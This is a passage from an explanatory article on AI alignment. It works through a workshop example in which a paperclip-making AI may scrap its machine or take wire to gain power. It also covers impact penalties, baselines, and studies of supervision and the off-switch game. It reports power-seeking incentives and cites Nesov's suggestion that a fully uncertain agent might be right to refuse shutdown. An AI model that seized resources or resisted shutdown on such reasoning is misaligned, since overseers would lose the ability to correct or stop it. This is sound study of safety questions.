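| A penalty for any change in its output, up or down | 7 | **10** | −2 |
| People's average output tomorrow | 17 | **20** | 8 |

An agent that cares only about its present goal scraps the machine. So does an indifferent agent, because it plans as if its goal won't change. An agent has a reason for restraint only if it cares now about the goal it will have tomorrow, as an agent that maximises aggregate utility does.

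Caring about tomorrow's output isn't enough, though. If the AI gives that output a weight of *w*, scrapping the machine is worth 12 + 5*w*, working normally is worth 10 + 10*w* and taking the wire is worth 8 + 20*w*. It scraps the machine when *w* is below about 0.27 and takes the wire when *w* is higher, so no weight makes it work normally. Expecting a new goal makes this agent careful only when gaining power reduces today's output enough. For example, if taking the wire left time for only 2 paperclips today, the AI would work normally for weights between 0.4 and 0.8.

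With a baseline, the AI no longer gains from having more than it would have had anyway. But if it could take the wire without losing any paperclips today, the capped version would score 20 either way and be indifferent to taking it. The penalty for any change would still rule out taking the wire, which is another reason to penalise gains as well as losses.

It also matters whose options the AI preserves. The AI can return the wire at any time, so taking it preserves the AI's own options but deprives everyone else of theirs. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), on AI that would care for people as a mother cares for a child, points out that the future-tasks method and attainable utility preservation both protect the agent's own options. The paper instead makes avoiding harm to the people affected a condition that comes before any other objective. Counting people's options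 still requires a baseline, because an AI that simply maximised them might stop people from using up their wire or eating their sushi.

### Complete uncertainty

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI alignment, has suggested that shutdown is the limiting case of mild optimization. An agent would shut down if it were as uncertain as possible about what it should want and had to choose something safe even if an adversary picked its preferences. In the workshop, any action could turn out badly by some standard, since even normal work uses wire that someone might have wanted to save. If the AI compares each option with doing nothing and considers only the worst case, it should do nothing.

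An agent that averages over possible goals, and expects to learn which one is right, has a reason to seek power now so that it can pursue the right goal once it learns which one that is. If the agent instead judges actions by their worst case across those goals, it doesn't seek power, but it also never does anything useful.

Nesov then questioned the suggestion, because an agent that shuts down gives up the chance to find out what is wanted and act on it, which is a loss by most preferences. Perhaps a completely uncertain agent should do nothing except stay open to correction. This might look just like shutdown if people or other systems could already find out what is wanted and act on it. If no such people or systems were left, the agent might be right to refuse to shut down.

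### Whether preference change is enough

No published result appears to derive mild optimization from an expected change of preference alone. Such a proof would need further premises because, in the workshop example, the same expectation can lead to scrapping the machine, working normally or taking the wire. Krakovna and colleagues come close to the idea, but they add the baseline and the weight on later tasks themselves. Their agent also searches as hard as any other maximiser, so although its objective is better, it still has an incentive to find any loophole in it.

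The closest result concerns uncertainty about a goal that stays the same. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) study a version of the off-switch game in which a robot always aims to satisfy a person and learns what that person wants from their choices. They prove that if the person sometimes makes mistakes, the robot will stay under supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about the person's utilities. For shutdown itself, they use a strict ranking in which an instruction to stop outweighs any amount of success at the task.
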